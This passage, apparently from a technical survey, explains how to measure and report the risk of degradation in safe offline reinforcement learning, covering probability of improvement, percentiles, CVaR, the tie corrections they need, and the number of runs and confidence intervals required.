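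Sawarni and colleagues repeat the procedure with five bonuses from 0 to 0.20. A larger bonus leads to more abstention and a policy closer to the baseline. They test the resulting policies one at a time on held-out data and return the first whose lower confidence bound on the gain is above zero. Because any of the five tests could give a false positive, each uses an error level of δ/5, which is 0.01 for their δ of 0.05.

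The experiments compare this learner with two variants of HCPI and with plain welfare maximization, which takes the policy with the highest estimated value as its only candidate. That candidate still has to pass a test against the baseline. One set of experiments varies the noise in the outcomes, and another varies the gap between the baseline and the optimal policy. The sample sizes run from 200 to 5,000, and the main text gives 100 replications per setting.

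The abstaining learner kept its mistake rate at or below 5%. Plain welfare maximization did better than the alternatives with 500 observations or fewer, but from 1,000 observations the abstaining learner had the highest improvement rate and the largest average gain across the gaps. Its stricter test may explain part of the reversal. A single candidate needs an estimated gain of about 1.64 standard errors to pass, but each of the abstaining learner's five needs about 2.33. If the true gain is two standard errors, a candidate passes the first test 64% of the time and the second 37%. The abstaining learner has up to five attempts, but they use the same data and similar policies, so they are far from independent. With more data, the standard error shrinks and the stricter threshold matters less.

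The main text reports the average gain "among accepted policies", which leaves out runs that fall back to the baseline. If a method changes the policy in 20% of runs and gains 0.10 each time, its average is 0.10 by this definition but 0.02 over all runs. The paper is also inconsistent about its scoring. According to the main text, the policy values are estimates, obtained by reweighting the simulated outcomes according to how likely each treatment was. The appendix describes 500 replications scored with the true outcomes under both treatments, which a simulation can supply. The appendix's procedure is preferable because errors in estimated values can make a harmful change look like an improvement.

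### Another measure with the same name

In the wider literature on reinforcement learning, "probability of improvement" usually means something else. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, use it to compare two algorithms, X and Y, over a collection of tasks such as video games. If X has N runs on task m with scores x_{m,1}, …, x_{m,N}, and Y has K runs with scores y_{m,1}, …, y_{m,K}, then

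P(X_m > Y_m) = (1 / NK) Σ_i Σ_j S(x_{m,i}, y_{m,j})

where S is 1 if the run of X has the higher score, ½ if the scores are equal, and 0 if the run of Y has the higher score. This is the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard tool for comparing two samples. The overall measure is its average over the M tasks:

P(X > Y) = (1 / M) Σ_m P(X_m > Y_m)

A value of 0.5 means that neither algorithm tends to beat the other. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, Agarwal and colleagues estimated only a 40–50% probability that the algorithm UCB-DrAC beats PLR, although a published paper had presented UCB-DrAC as better.

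The formula compares every run of X with every run of Y, so it doesn't account for pairing by dataset. Suppose Y performs at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 on three datasets, and X performs at 0.41, 0.46 and 0.51 on the same three. X is better on every dataset, but it wins only six of the nine possible comparisons, so the measure is 0.67.

P(X > Y) can also be high when neither algorithm beats the policy now in use. If every run of X in the gridworld ends at 0.35 and every run of Y ends at 0.30, P(X > Y) is 1, but both algorithms have a degradation rate of 100%.

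An evaluator could put the baseline in the place of Y, with a single fixed score of ρ_b. For one task the formula then reduces to

probability of improvement + ½ × tie rate

with "probability of improvement" back in the sense of beating the baseline. The half point for ties makes sense when the question is which of two algorithms tends to score higher, but it gives a method that always falls back a score of 0.5. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022) goes further in comparing several algorithms with a standard one, PPO, on 61 Atari games. Its main measure counts a tie as a full win, because the aim is to check that a new algorithm improves on PPO or at least matches it. It calls the version with half points "strict". Applied to the four invented methods from the earlier table, the three rules give very different scores:

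| Method | Ties count 0 | Ties count ½ | Ties count 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always changes the policy | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Often falls back | 0.20 | 0.595 | 0.99 |
| Nearly always falls back | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Always falls back | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If ties count as full wins, a method that never changes the baseline policy gets a perfect score. The score then equals 1 minus the degradation rate, so it measures safety reasonably well but improvement poorly.

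### What a count leaves out

None of these rates depends on the size of a gain or loss. For example, suppose two methods both perform at 0.55 in 95 of 100 gridworld runs. In the remaining five, the first performs at 0.39, while the second never reaches the goal and performs at 0. Both have a degradation rate of 5%, and even their averages are close, at 0.542 and 0.523. Percentiles and CVaR are meant to show this kind of difference.

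Gains also vary in size. In a simulation with 2,500 candidate policies, *SNPL* compared a method that tests every candidate on all the data with one that uses a quarter of the data to choose a single candidate and the rest to test it. The first method changed the policy in 54% of runs and the second in 51%, a difference within the margin of error. But the second method's average gain was about 40% larger (0.051 versus 0.036).

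The count is still worth reporting because the operator has to choose between switching to the new policy and keeping the old one. A hospital director who has no idea what a return of 0.4 means can use the statement "The new policy was better in 93 of 100 repetitions and worse in five." The count also needs no common scale, because an evaluator only has to know which of the two policies performs better in each environment. Normalizing performance requires the performance of the optimal policy, which is often unknown outside small problems.

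## Computing the 10th and 1st percentile, and reading them beside the average

The percentile and CVaR (conditional value at risk) reflect the size of the losses, which a count of degradations leaves out. To compute either, an evaluator sorts the runs by performance and looks at the worst ones.

### Sorting the runs

Write ρ_(1) for the worst performance among N runs, ρ_(2) for the second worst, and so on up to ρ_(N). For a level of X%, let k be X% of N, so that k = 100 at the 10% level with 1,000 runs. Then

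X-th percentile = ρ_(k)

X%-CVaR = (ρ_(1) + ρ_(2) + … + ρ_(k)) / k

The percentile is the best of the k worst runs, and CVaR is the average of those k runs. Laroche and colleagues compute CVaR this way and note that the 100%-CVaR is the ordinary average, because it includes every run.

Suppose the three worst of 20 gridworld runs score 0.10, 0.36 and 0.41. At the 10% level, k is 2, so the 10th percentile is 0.36 and the 10%-CVaR is (0.10 + 0.36)/2 = 0.23.

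If X% of N is not a whole number, the evaluator needs a rounding rule. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) rounds down, so 2.5 runs out of 25 become 2. The evaluator could also give the third run half weight and divide by 2.5. With fewer than 100 runs, rounding down leaves no runs at the 1% level. Software often interpolates instead. For the 20 runs above, the percentile function in NumPy, a widely used Python library, returns 0.405 by default, a point between the second and third worst runs. That is above the baseline of 0.40, while 0.36 is below it, so a paper with few runs should state its rule.

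Names and signs also vary. Both measures come from finance, where the percentile is called "value at risk", CVaR is often called "expected shortfall", and analysts usually write losses as positive numbers. Some authors label the level by the share they leave out, so a "95%-CVaR" may be the average of the worst 5%. If a low score is good, as with a count of compromised machines, the worst runs are at the high end of the sorted list.

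### Three methods with the same average

Three invented methods each average 0.448 over 1,000 runs in an environment where the baseline performs at 0.40. Method A performs at 0.46 in 850 runs and at 0.38 in the other 150. Method B performs at 0.455 in 980 runs and at 0.105 in the other 20. Method C finds a much better policy, at 0.56, in 300 runs and falls back to the baseline in the other 700.

| Measure | A | B | C | Best to worst |
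|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.448 | equal |
| Probability of improvement | 85% | 98% | 30% | B, A, C |
| Degradation rate | 15% | 2% | 0% | C, B, A |
| 10th percentile | 0.38 | 0.455 | 0.40 | B, C, A |
| 10%-CVaR | 0.38 | 0.385 | 0.40 | C, B, A |
| 1st percentile | 0.38 | 0.105 | 0.40 | C, A, B |
| 1%-CVaR | 0.38 | 0.105 | 0.40 | C, A, B |

Most of the entries can be read directly from the sorted lists. The 100th worst run of method B is one of the 980 good ones, so its 10th percentile is 0.455. Its 10th worst run is one of the 20 bad ones, so its 1st percentile is 0.105. Its 10%-CVaR averages all 20 bad runs with 80 good ones, which gives (20 × 0.105 + 80 × 0.455)/100 = 0.385.

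The six measures listed below the average produce four different rankings. A reader given the average and the 10th percentile would choose B, but a reader given the average and the 1st percentile would rank B last. Method C has no bad runs and ranks first on four of the six measures, but it makes no change in 70% of runs. Method A never ranks first, but it beats B at the 1% level because A's bad runs are common and mild, while B's are rare and severe.

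### What the 10% and 1% levels pick up

If ten operators each trained a policy on their own log, on average one of them would do no better than the 10th percentile, so a result that poor is ordinary bad luck. About one operator in a hundred would do no better than the 1st percentile, which is where a rare, catastrophic policy would appear.

Suppose a method performs well except in a share f of its runs, which fall short of the others by d. For method B, f is 2% and d is 0.35. These failures don't change the percentile at level p if f is smaller than p. They lower the average by d × f, which is 0.007 for B. They lower the CVaR at level p by d × f/p, or by d once f is at least p. B's 10%-CVaR is therefore 0.07 below its usual performance, and its 1%-CVaR is 0.35 below. A rare failure affects the 10%-CVaR ten times as much as the average, and the 1%-CVaR up to a hundred times as much.

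With both CVaRs, a reader can also work out how the merely unlucky runs did. The average of the runs between the worst 1% and the worst 10% is

(10 × 10%-CVaR − 1%-CVaR) / 9

The formula gives 0.416 for method B, which is above the baseline, so a few terrible runs pull its 10%-CVaR down to 0.385. For method A it gives 0.38, so the worst tenth of its runs is uniformly mediocre. The formula is useful when a paper publishes only CVaRs.

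Theory doesn't single out the 10% or 1% level, and the number of runs limits which levels an experimenter can report. Laroche and colleagues had 100,000 runs per setting in the gridworld and reported the 10%, 1% and 0.1% levels, so even the 0.1% level averaged 100 runs. For the helicopter task, they had 300 runs and reported only the 10%-CVaR; a 1%-CVaR would have averaged three runs.

The evaluator should fix the level before seeing the results, especially for a percentile. Method B's 2nd percentile is 0.105 and its 3rd is 0.455, so moving the level by one point changes the reported result from a failure to a success. CVaR changes more gradually, from 0.105 at the 2% level to 0.222 at 3%, 0.315 at 5% and 0.385 at 10%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, prove that CVaR is continuous in the level for any distribution. They also show that an estimated percentile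 may not converge even with unlimited data. If B's true failure rate were exactly 2%, the estimated 2nd percentile would keep switching between 0.105 and 0.455 as the experimenter added runs, but the 2%-CVaR would converge to 0.105.

### Percentile or CVaR: what each paper reports

Papers on offline policy improvement use both measures, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the method. The original SPIBB experiments report CVaR. So does *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019), which introduced Soft-SPIBB, a variant that allows small changes to the baseline even for actions with little data. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) reports the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 trials, which is the average of the worst 100, and calls it "the more interesting metric when talking about safety".

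Simão and colleagues, two of whom had worked on both earlier papers, switched to true percentiles, at the 10% and 1% levels, and note the difference in a footnote. Swazinna and colleagues also report a true 10th percentile, computed over late checkpoints pooled from five seeds. An earlier paper from the same group, *Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives as its reason that nobody can know beforehand which policies will perform well. In the later paper, Swazinna and colleagues say the figure should show how well an algorithm performs "at least". This slightly overstates what it shows, since a tenth of the pooled evaluations are worse, possibly by a lot.

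Bates and colleagues recommend reporting CVaR alongside average performance, but theirs is over episodes, so it doesn't belong beside a CVaR over runs.

CVaR can never be above the percentile at the same level, because it is the average of the k worst runs and the percentile is the best of those k. The two are equal only if all k runs perform the same, as they do for methods A and C. If performance follows a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations below the mean and the 10%-CVaR is 1.75 below, which makes the 10%-CVaR a stricter standard, roughly equal to the 4th percentile. At the 1% level, the percentile is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean and the CVaR is 2.67 below. A much wider gap between the percentile and the CVaR than in the normal case suggests that a few runs are far worse than the rest.

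The gap exists because CVaR depends on how bad the worst runs are, and the percentile does not. If method B's 20 bad runs performed at 0 instead of 0.105, its 10th percentile would still be 0.455, but its 10%-CVaR would fall from 0.385 to 0.364, below that of method A. As Acerbi and Tasche explain, the percentile gives the smallest loss in the worst X% of cases, while CVaR gives the expected loss in those cases. They find it strange that financial risk managers so often ask for the smallest loss.

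### A coding error that ties cause

Acerbi and Tasche show that averaging every run at or below the Xth percentile gives the wrong CVaR when several results equal that percentile, because the average then includes more than X% of the runs.

With method B the error is as large as it can be. Its 10th percentile is 0.455, and all 1,000 runs perform at 0.455 or less, so the shortcut returns the overall average of 0.448 as the "10%-CVaR". Averaging only the runs strictly below 0.455 returns 0.105. The correct value is 0.385. A program that sorts the runs and counts off the first k gets this right without any special treatment. For someone who prefers the conditional form, Acerbi and Tasche supply a correction, which with the signs of performance reads

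X%-CVaR = (S − q × (F − p)) / p

Here p is the level as a fraction, q is the percentile, F is the share of runs at or below q, and S is the sum of those runs' performances divided by N. For method B, this is (0.448 − 0.455 × 0.9)/0.1 = 0.385.

Ties are rare when every run trains a different neural network, but common in offline policy improvement with a fallback, where hundreds of runs may perform exactly as well as the baseline. If 5% of runs score 0.10, 80% fall back to the baseline's 0.40 and the rest do better, the 10%-CVaR is 0.25, but the shortcut gives 0.38. Published definitions don't always correct for ties. Bates and colleagues, for example, use the uncorrected conditional average and cite Acerbi and Tasche for the concept.

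### Arguments from finance

Banks have argued over value at risk and expected shortfall for decades. According to *Coherence and elicitability* (2013), value at risk was then the most common measure in banking and finance, and in 2012 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was considering a switch to expected shortfall.

Much of the case for CVaR rests on the axioms for a "coherent" risk measure. A position that can't lose money should have no positive risk. Doubling a position should double its risk, and adding a guaranteed gain should lower the risk by that amount. The percentile satisfies these three axioms but fails the fourth, subadditivity, which requires the risk of two positions together to be at most the sum of their separate risks.

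The failure can occur with policies as well as portfolios. Suppose two hospitals each train a policy on their own records. Each policy has a 94% chance of gaining 0.05 over the baseline and a 6% chance of losing 0.30, independently of the other. The 10th percentile for each hospital is a gain of 0.05, so each update appears safe on its own. But the chance that at least one policy is bad is 11.6%, so the 10th percentile of their combined result is a loss of 0.25. The 10%-CVaR is a loss of 0.16 for each hospital and 0.26 for both together, which is less than twice 0.16, as the axiom requires.

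Acerbi and Tasche consider the axiom so basic that they refuse to call value at risk a risk measure. The axiom matters in banking because a regulator who has checked each branch's reserves wants to be sure that the whole bank is covered. It matters little to someone who will install one policy in one place, because there is nothing to add up. Value at risk also doesn't reflect how severe the worst cases are, which matters to both the regulator and the person installing a policy. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) ranks this as a more serious defect than violating the axiom.

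The same property is also an argument against CVaR, because a statistic that depends on the severity of the worst results also depends on errors in them. Suppose a simulator fault records one of method A's 1,000 runs as −10. The 1st percentile stays at 0.38, but the 1%-CVaR drops to −0.66. *Coherence and elicitability* reports that no measure in a broad family that includes CVaR can be both subadditive and robust. It calls for regulators to give robustness as much thought as coherence.

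In policy evaluation, though, an outlier is often what the evaluator is looking for. If the −10 came from a policy that really would fly the helicopter into the ground, a measure that barely moves in response is a poor guide. The evaluator has to retest the worst few policies to find out whether it did. Some training runs also fail and return no policy. Leaving them out would thin the tail, so the evaluator should record whatever policy the operator would have ended up with, which may well be the baseline.

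Another objection is that CVaR is not elicitable. A measure is elicitable if some scoring rule gives its best expected score to the forecaster who reports the true value. For the 10th percentile, such a rule applies a penalty of 0.9 per unit when the result falls below the forecast and 0.1 per unit when it falls above. No such rule exists for CVaR alone, which makes competing forecasts of it hard to compare. Banks have this problem because they see only one result per day and must judge their risk models by it. An experimenter with a simulator can simply average the worst runs, so the objection matters little there. It would matter more if several analysts predicted a method's CVaR from one log and someone wanted to know whose prediction was best.

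*What is the best risk measure in practice?* compares risk measures on coherence, robustness and elicitability, and concludes that expected shortfall seems the best choice despite some difficulties in estimating and checking it. This conclusion also applies to experiments with many runs. Both numbers come from the same sorted list, so there is little reason to publish only one.

### One curve behind all the measures

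The percentiles, CVaR, the average and the degradation rate can all be computed from the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the share of runs that perform at x or worse. For method B, F is 0 below 0.105, 0.02 from 0.105 until just below 0.455, and 1 from 0.455 upward.

The degradation rate is the height of the curve just to the left of the baseline's performance on the horizontal axis, which leaves out ties with the baseline. The 10th percentile is the performance at which the curve first reaches a height of 0.10, meaning a share of 10%. CVaR is the average of all the percentiles from 0 up to X, and the average performance is the average of all the percentiles from 0 to 100.

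This gives an exact link between the percentile and the degradation rate. Let k again be X% of N, a whole number.

1. If the k-th worst run performs at least as well as the baseline, so do all the runs above it in the ranking. At most k − 1 runs can then be degradations, and the degradation rate is below X%.
2. If the k-th worst run performs worse than the baseline, so do the k − 1 runs below it. The degradation rate is then X% or more.

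A 10th percentile above the baseline therefore means a degradation rate of at most 10%, and a 1st percentile above it means at most 1%. If the 10th percentile is above the baseline and the 1st is below, the rate is between 1% and 10%, as with Method B, where it is 2%. When a percentile is strictly above the baseline, every run at or above that percentile beats the baseline rather than tying with it, so the probability of improvement is at least 90% for the 10th percentile and 99% for the 1st. This may not hold when the percentile only equals the baseline. Method C's 10th percentile does, and its probability of improvement is only 30%.

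Simão and colleagues report both percentiles and the probability of improvement for the helicopter task, so readers can check how the percentiles relate to that probability. The baseline averages 2.27.

| Method and number of transitions | 10th percentile | 1st percentile | Implied probability of improvement | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB, 3,000 | 2.71 | 2.31 | at least 99% | 99.0% |
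| SPIBB, 3,000 | 2.36 | 1.90 | 90% to 99% | 92.8% |
| RaMDP, 10,000 | 2.13 | 0.23 | at most 90% | 87.6% |

(RaMDP lowers the estimated reward of actions that appear rarely in the log. Both SPIBB methods in the table had access to the true baseline.)

A 10%-CVaR at or above the baseline guarantees a degradation rate below 10%, because CVaR is never above the percentile. A 10%-CVaR below the baseline proves only that at least one run was worse than the baseline. Method B has a 10%-CVaR of 0.385 and a degradation rate of 2%. In their heatmaps, Laroche and colleagues color a cell green if the 1%-CVaR is above the baseline and red if it is below. A green cell means that fewer than 1% of runs were worse than the baseline, but this can also be true of a red cell. For example, if 200 of 100,000 runs had a normalized performance of −2 and all the others 0.1, the 1%-CVaR would be −0.32 and the cell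 would be red, even though the degradation rate would be 0.2%.

The same curve connects the percentile to the safety constraint, which allows at most a share δ of runs to fall below the baseline by more than a tolerance ζ. The smallest ζ at which a method meets the constraint in an experiment is therefore the baseline minus the percentile at level δ, or zero if that percentile is above the baseline. With δ = 10%, method A needs a tolerance of 0.02 and method B needs none. With δ = 1%, A still needs 0.02, but B needs 0.295. An operator who has already chosen δ should ask for the percentile at that level, even if it is neither 10% nor 1%.

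If the environment changes from run to run, the same links hold for normalized performance, with 0 as the baseline.

### Matching the measure to the deployment

Some policies, such as a crop plan or a course of treatment, are deployed once and stay in place. The operator gets one draw from the distribution of runs, so the average is a weak guide. None of method B's runs, for example, produces its average of 0.448. The natural measure to check first is the 1%-CVaR, which shows how much the operator stands to lose in the cases that can't be undone, followed by the degradation rate. Method C is the best of the three on both measures, and its 70% chance of no change is acceptable if a mistake is permanent. Between A and B, the operator has to decide whether a 2% chance of losing 0.295 is worse than a 15% chance of losing 0.02. If a collapse would be intolerable even once in a thousand deployments,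 the 1% level isn't strict enough, and the experiment should also report the 0.1%-CVaR.

Suppose a company runs 50 sites, and each site trains a policy on its own log. Good and bad luck largely cancel out across the company. With method B, at least eight sites would have to fail before the company did worse than under the baseline, and the chance of that is far below one in 10,000. The company's owner can therefore go by the average, on which the three methods are equal. The people at each site can't, because with method B there is a 64% chance that at least one site ends up at 0.105, and with method A seven or eight sites will typically be slightly worse off. If the sites are hospitals, the degradation rate and the 1%-CVaR per site should be reported beside the average.

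This works only if the sites are independent. If they all receive the same policy, trained on one log, the company has made a single draw, and under method B there is a 2% chance that all 50 sites drop to 0.105 together. Unless the company can recall the policy quickly, this is the irreversible case again at 50 times the scale.

When updates are frequent and easy to reverse, bad policies don't stay in use for long. If a team retrains a recommendation system every week, notices a degradation after one day and switches back to the baseline, a bad policy does a seventh of its usual damage. The average gain over the baseline, which was 0.048 for all three methods, rises to 0.053 for B and 0.051 for A, and stays at 0.048 for C. In this setting, the probability of improvement and the average gain matter most, and method B is the best choice.

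However, the team can reverse a loss quickly only if it notices it, and small losses are harder to detect. The number of episodes needed to detect a loss grows with the inverse square of its size, so a loss of 0.02 takes over 200 times as many episodes to detect as one of 0.295. The team would catch B's failures almost at once, but A's could easily go unnoticed all week, which would bring its average gain back to 0.048. The 10th percentile is therefore more useful here than the 1st, because it shows whether the mild degradations that monitoring is likely to miss are common. Falling back to the baseline also gives up less here, since the team can try again with new data the following week. If each week's log gave method C an independent 30% chance of finding its better policy, it would have an 83% chance of doing so within five weeks.

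## How many runs the estimates need

Any degradation rate, percentile or CVaR computed from a set of runs is an estimate of its value over infinitely many runs. Tail estimates need far more runs than averages do. With few runs, tail estimates also tend to be too optimistic, because a small experiment can easily miss the bad outcomes.

### The chance of seeing a bad run at all

Each independent run has a 90% chance of scoring above the method's true 10th percentile. With five runs, a common number in deep reinforcement learning, the chance that all of them score above it is 0.9^5, or 59%. The worst of the five therefore has a 41% chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a 5% chance of falling below the 1st. An experimenter needs 29 runs for a 95% chance that at least one falls below the 10th percentile, and 299 runs for the 1st.

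In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), DQN learns a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of training runs go badly wrong, so a set of ten has about a 60% chance of containing no failures. The ten runs in the example contained none, and four of the confidence intervals computed from them were too high to include the true average. The paper found that about 20 runs were enough to show the variation in this case, but another set of 20 would still have a 36% chance of containing no failures.

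A few runs can also agree by chance, making a method look more consistent than it is. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. On two of the tasks, the 95% interval for the average was narrower with three seeds than with all 20. On the hardest tasks, the interval with 20 seeds still extended about 30% of the average to either side, because training occasionally produced no useful policy.

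Estimating the tail also takes many more runs than observing one bad result. With 100 runs, the 1%-CVaR is the performance of the single worst run. With 1,000 runs, it is the average of the worst ten. The gridworld experiments used 100,000 runs, so it is the average of the worst 1,000, and Laroche and colleagues could leave out the error bars because they were too thin to draw.

The invented method B from earlier performs at 0.455 in 98% of runs and at 0.105 in the other 2%, against a baseline of 0.40. Its true 1%-CVaR is 0.105, but in 13% of experiments with 100 runs, no run would fail and the estimate would be 0.455. Its true 10%-CVaR is 0.385, below the baseline, but in 40% of such experiments, at most one run would fail and the estimate would be above the baseline.

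Even without rare collapses, tail estimates need more runs than the average does. If performance is normally distributed, estimating the 10th percentile as precisely as the average takes about three times as many runs, and estimating the 10%-CVaR takes nearly four times as many. The 1st percentile takes 14 times as many, and the 1%-CVaR takes 21 times as many.

### Intervals for a degradation rate

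If runs are independent, the number of degradations in N runs follows a binomial distribution, and an evaluator can compute an exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for the true rate. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use the upper end of such an interval to decide whether to accept a policy supplied by an outside vendor. For k failures in N trials, at a confidence of 1 − δ,

upper bound = the (1 − δ) quantile of the Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution.

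This is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability δ. In Python, `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.95, k+1, N-k)` computes it for 95% confidence. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% on each side, so five degradations in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from 1.6% to 11.3%.

If a method shows no degradations in N runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability of degradation, p, solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives roughly p = 3/N (the "rule of three"). A method with no degradations in 300 runs may still degrade in up to about 1% of cases, or up to about 14% if there were only 20 runs.

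The textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. For five degradations in 100 runs it gives 0.7% to 9.3%, but for none it gives 0% to 0%. GS and colleagues reject it because a safe method's failure rate should be close to zero, where this problem arises. The Wilson interval is an approximation that works much better near 0% and 100%. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses it for the share of training seeds that learn to reach a certain phase of a task. When all 50 seeds succeed, the interval is 92.9% to 100%, which matches the exact method to one decimal place.

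An evaluator can also use this calculation to choose the number of runs in advance. The table gives the smallest number of runs needed to rule out a degradation rate above a chosen limit with 95% confidence.

| Degradations observed | Limit 10% | Limit 5% | Limit 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The number of runs has to stay fixed once the experiment starts. If an evaluator plans 299 runs, sees one degradation and extends the experiment to 473, the method gets two chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

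The estimate depends as much on what counts as a trial as on the formula. GS and colleagues test one finished policy, so their trials are episodes. An estimate of the risk that training produces a bad policy needs whole training runs as its trials. Bates and colleagues test each of 25 training runs for 1,000 episodes, which gives 25,000 episodes but only 25 trials of this kind.

Showing that two methods differ usually takes more runs than putting an upper limit on the risk of one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which covers using reinforcement learning to further train existing models, estimates that confirming a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method and a gain of 2 points about 100, because the number of seeds needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain. Comparing degradation rates can take even more runs. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a rate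 of 5% and one of 2%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires nearly 600 independent runs per method. Training both methods on the same datasets can reduce this number considerably.

### Intervals for percentiles and CVaR

The binomial distribution also gives a confidence interval for a percentile, whatever the distribution of performance. Out of 100 independent runs, between 5 and 16 will fall below the true 10th percentile with a probability of 95.6%. That percentile therefore lies between the 5th and the 17th worst run with at least 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs, the interval goes from about the 82nd to the 120th worst.

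With 1,000 runs, a two-sided 95% interval for the 1st percentile extends from the 4th worst result to the 18th worst. Simão and colleagues used 1,000 datasets per algorithm in the helicopter task, so each 1st percentile they report has roughly this uncertainty. It may be large for RaMDP, whose 1st percentile is far below its 10th. With fewer than 368 runs, the interval for the 1st percentile has no lower end, because the true value may well be worse than any observed result. The same is true for the 10th percentile with fewer than 36 runs.

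Often only a lower bound on the 10th percentile matters. The first column of the table above can also be used for this. The worst of 29 runs is a 95% lower bound, as is the second worst of 46 or the third worst of 61.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* recommends tolerance intervals, which are related to these bounds. A tolerance interval should contain a chosen share of all future runs with a chosen confidence. The paper's example uses 50 runs of DQN to cover 90% of runs with 95% confidence. An exact interval for that example must extend from the worst of the 50 runs to the best. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) compares the lower ends of tolerance intervals and concludes that reusing stored experience more often during training improves the worst runs.

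CVaR has no comparable interval unless the evaluator knows how bad performance can get. A thousand good runs can't exclude a one-in-10,000 collapse, and a deep enough collapse would drag the true CVaR down to any level. If performance has a known floor, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution can lie from the true one, supplies a cautious bound:

1. Compute ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2N), which is 0.039 for 1,000 runs and δ = 5%.
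2. Assume that an extra share ε of runs performs at the floor.
3. Fill the rest of the worst 10% with the worst runs actually observed, and average.

In the gridworld the floor is 0. If 1,000 runs of method B contain 20 failures, the estimated 10%-CVaR is 0.385, but the bound is 0.21. With 100,000 runs and the same failure rate, the bound rises to 0.37. With 100 runs, ε is 0.12, which is larger than the tail's probability of 0.10, so the bound equals the floor and is useless.

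### Where the bootstrap fails

Most researchers would use the bootstrap instead. They would draw N runs with replacement from the N observed runs, recompute the measure, repeat this thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Chan and colleagues recommend the bootstrap for CVaR across runs, and stress that evaluators must resample whole runs and recompute the measure each time.

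The procedure works only if the observed runs represent the tail reasonably well, since a resampled set can never contain anything worse than the worst observed run. Suppose an evaluator bootstraps the 1st percentile from 100 runs. The true value is lower than every observed run in 0.99^100, or 37%, of experiments, and the whole interval is then too high, so a nominal 95% interval misses at least 37% of the time. The 1%-CVaR is lower than the 1st percentile, so its interval also misses at least 37% of the time. If method B shows no failures in 100 runs, every resampled set gives 0.455 and the interval has zero width.

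With 100 runs, the worst 10% contains ten runs, which is enough to use the bootstrap as a rough guide. Relying on it is still risky if one or two of those ten are far worse than the others, because the lower end of the interval then depends on how often the resampling picks them.

### Runs that share a dataset

All the calculations so far assume independent runs, but the 300 helicopter runs of Laroche and colleagues shared 20 datasets, with 15 trainings on each. If r is the share of the variance in performance that comes from the datasets, and S is the number of trainings per dataset, then for estimating an average the N runs are worth

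N / (1 + (S − 1) r)

independent ones. With N = 300 and S = 15, that is 125 for r = 0.1, about 38 for r = 0.5 and 20 for r = 1.

Suppose 30 of the 300 runs are degradations. Treating the runs as independent gives an interval of about 7% to 14% for the degradation rate. But if all 30 came from two of the 20 datasets, the sample is effectively two failures in 20, and the interval is 1.2% to 31.7%. If there are no degradations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% when the runs are treated as independent, but 20 datasets without a degradation give an upper limit of 14% on the share of bad datasets.

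The bootstrap can take this into account by resampling datasets instead of runs:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw 20 datasets, with replacement, from the 20
    for each dataset drawn, take all 15 of its runs
        (a dataset drawn twice contributes its runs twice)
    compute the measure on the resulting 300 runs
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the 10,000 values
```

Resampling the seeds within each dataset as well would count part of the training noise twice. Resampling only the datasets avoids this, but it still can't account for datasets that were never drawn. With 20 datasets, there is a 12% chance that none comes from the worst 10% of possible datasets, and an 82% chance that none comes from the worst 1%.

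More datasets with fewer trainings on each would usually have been a better use of the same computer time. According to Laroche and colleagues, generating a helicopter log of 10,000 transitions takes five seconds, and counting how often similar situations occur in it takes about 20 minutes. Training a policy then takes around 25 minutes, and testing it takes 15. The count is needed only once per dataset, so 20 datasets with 15 trainings each take about 207 hours. The same time would be enough for 206 datasets with one training each. Although this gives 94 fewer runs, they are all independent. Their average is therefore a more precise estimate, unless differences between datasets account for less than about 3% of the variance. The preliminary experiment, in which one log happened to suit DQN, suggests that the share is much larger.

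Training only once on each dataset also lets the exact intervals apply without correction. But the experimenter then can't tell whether a bad result came from the logs or from chance in training. Training twice on each dataset is enough to estimate how much each contributes.

### Advice written for a handful of runs

The two best-known sets of recommendations come from research on learning by interaction, where studies usually compare algorithms over many tasks. Chan and colleagues recommend reporting CVaR across runs together with several measures of spread, and keeping settings such as the number of test episodes the same for every algorithm. To compare two algorithms, they randomly reassign the runs between them many times and check how often this produces a difference at least as large as the observed one. They also correct for the number of comparisons.

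Chan and colleagues had 30 runs per task in simulated robot control, but only five per game on 60 Atari games. With five runs, the CVaR at any level up to 20% is just the score of the worst run. They rank the algorithms by score on each game and average the rankings across games. This can show that one algorithm tends to have better worst runs than another, but not how often either fails on a particular game.

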